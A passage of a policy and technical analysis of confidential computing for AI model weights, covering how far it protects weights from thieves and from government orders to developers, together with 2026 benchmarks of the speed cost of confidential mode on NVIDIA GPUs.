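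RAND comes closest to addressing compulsion. Most of its analysis of state attackers assumes that a foreign nation is trying to copy the weights in secret, but it warns that companies will have a "significantly harder time" in countries whose intelligence services have used state power for cyber or physical operations at home. It also lists "organizational leverage attacks" and "organizationally approved access" among the ways to obtain weights through people. Those names suggest that RAND considered pressure on whole companies as well as on individual employees.

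Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of a security risk: anyone who can edit the key service's policy can technically decrypt the weights. Their example is a thief who takes over a developer's administrator account at Amazon Web Services, but the developer's own administrator could decrypt the weights in almost exactly the same way if the company's lawyers gave instructions to comply with an order.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest several defences against theft of model weights. The developer could log every use of the key, or keep the key service offline except when a program needs to load the weights. It could also run the key service inside the TEE, so the key never leaves it. The two companies say RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this last option, code that is audited and signed in advance, and protection against physical attacks.

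For the most dangerous models, another option is to keep the weights even from the developer, because a readable copy is an easier target for thieves. The developer could train the model inside a TEE, or train it on well-guarded ordinary servers, encrypt the weights, and immediately destroy the readable copy. If it also gave up the power to approve a program that exports the weights, this defense against spies would also make it less able to obey an order to hand them over.

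A developer can decrypt its model weights with its own key, so it could be compelled to hand them over even if it can't access its users' queries. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* doesn't make this distinction. It states that a provider can't access users' queries and that a subpoena can't compel them, then says that anyone who wanted to take the model's weights would have to break the same protections, which is true only of a thief without the key.

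Developers' wish to keep control of their weights could be used against them in court. *AI Security Priorities* recommends confidential computing partly because it lets companies run models on other people's hardware while "retaining control over proprietary weights". OpenAI promises foreign partners that it will itself approve all access. A lawyer could quote statements like these to argue that a developer has legal control of weights on someone else's server.

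Confidential computing also protects only the weights file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the earlier framework to the research ideas behind AI models, which are spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some of these ideas could be explained in a short conversation. An authority that wanted to know how a developer trained its model could demand documents or question its researchers, and securing the weights would not prevent this.

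Public government action in 2026 also focused on developers. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes a federal framework that followed an executive order in June. The government had not published it by mid-October, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A licensing system puts conditions on the company that wants to release a model, and the company must meet them even if its cloud operator can't read the weights.

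### How ready the GPUs were by late 2026

The H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, according to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025). In its May 2024 post, OpenAI described the technology as nascent, with early versions just reaching the market. By late 2026, researchers had tested it on several of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, and companies were using it to serve AI models to the public.

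The speed penalty varies with the workload. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly steady loss of throughput on the H100, although the larger of two models reached its limit at fewer simultaneous requests with protection than without it. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the penalty on the newer H200 was high for short inputs and small batches but shrank as inputs and batches grew.

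Asad and Grunseid's tests on the B200, a later GPU, help explain this pattern. Each command that the main processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, because it must pass through an encrypted channel. They wrote a small program that imitates a language model producing text and sends about 181 commands per step. Each step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. When they recorded the commands beforehand and sent them as a single unit, the slowdown fell to 4 percent. Larger batches also reduce the slowdown, because the GPU does more work per command.

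Encrypting the traffic between GPUs also slows the model, mostly while it processes the prompt. In one set of runs on eight GPUs, throughput fell 14 percent with answers of 256 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), but only 1 percent with answers of 2,048 tokens. Spreading a model over fewer GPUs reduces this traffic. With four GPUs instead of eight, the throughput loss in a typical workload fell from about 3 percent to 1.5 percent, and they still produced 94 percent as much text as the eight.

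Speed is therefore no longer a good reason to avoid confidential computing when serving a model. *AI Security Priorities* describes a "substantial" gap between demonstrations and production systems, but attributes it to other problems. Companies have to manage keys for many machines, different TEEs have no common attestation format, and engineers need ways to investigate faults without looking at the protected data. The industry leaders, officials and experts behind the agenda still ranked confidential computing fourth among priorities in AI security.

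The services that Apple, WhatsApp and Cohere already run mainly protect users' prompts. Cohere's *Security Model* lists the supplier of the model's weights among the parties that should be unable to read those prompts. For the largest AI developers, *AI Security Priorities* reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were working on confidential inference for Azure, and Amazon and Anthropic for AWS. It describes these projects as under way, so a developer's interest in the technology doesn't show that its best models already run inside TEEs.

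Physical attacks remain the biggest weakness for a developer that uses someone else's machines. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights and run the model but have no command for copying the weights out. It would use a special-purpose chip with a separate area for weights that the developer could write to only once. Firms in the field estimate that developing tamper resistance against the strongest states would take 18 months to four years. The complete device is probably several years away.

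Such a module would make it much harder for a host to comply with an order, especially abroad. It would not affect an order to a developer that has another copy of the weights. Even with a perfect module, a government could query the model many times and train an imitation on its answers, which the agenda treats as an unsolved problem.

Confidential computing is less advanced for training than for inference. Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss in training on a single eight-GPU server, and it rose to 24 percent with a lower-precision number format that normally speeds training up. They did not measure training across several machines, which developers need for their largest models.

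Sending data between GPUs over a network would probably be slower still. Network cards can normally put data directly into a GPU's memory, but confidential mode blocks this on the tested hardware. The data must instead pass through the main processors at both ends, over an encrypted channel that carries about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. A new standard called TDISP could restore the direct route by letting a confidential virtual machine accept the network card and GPU as trusted devices, but the hardware and drivers it needs were not yet available for that system.

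*AI Security Priorities* notes that most confidential computing projects focus on inference, even though training systems hold equally sensitive material. That material includes saved copies of models, which a developer could hand over no matter how strict its release policy is.
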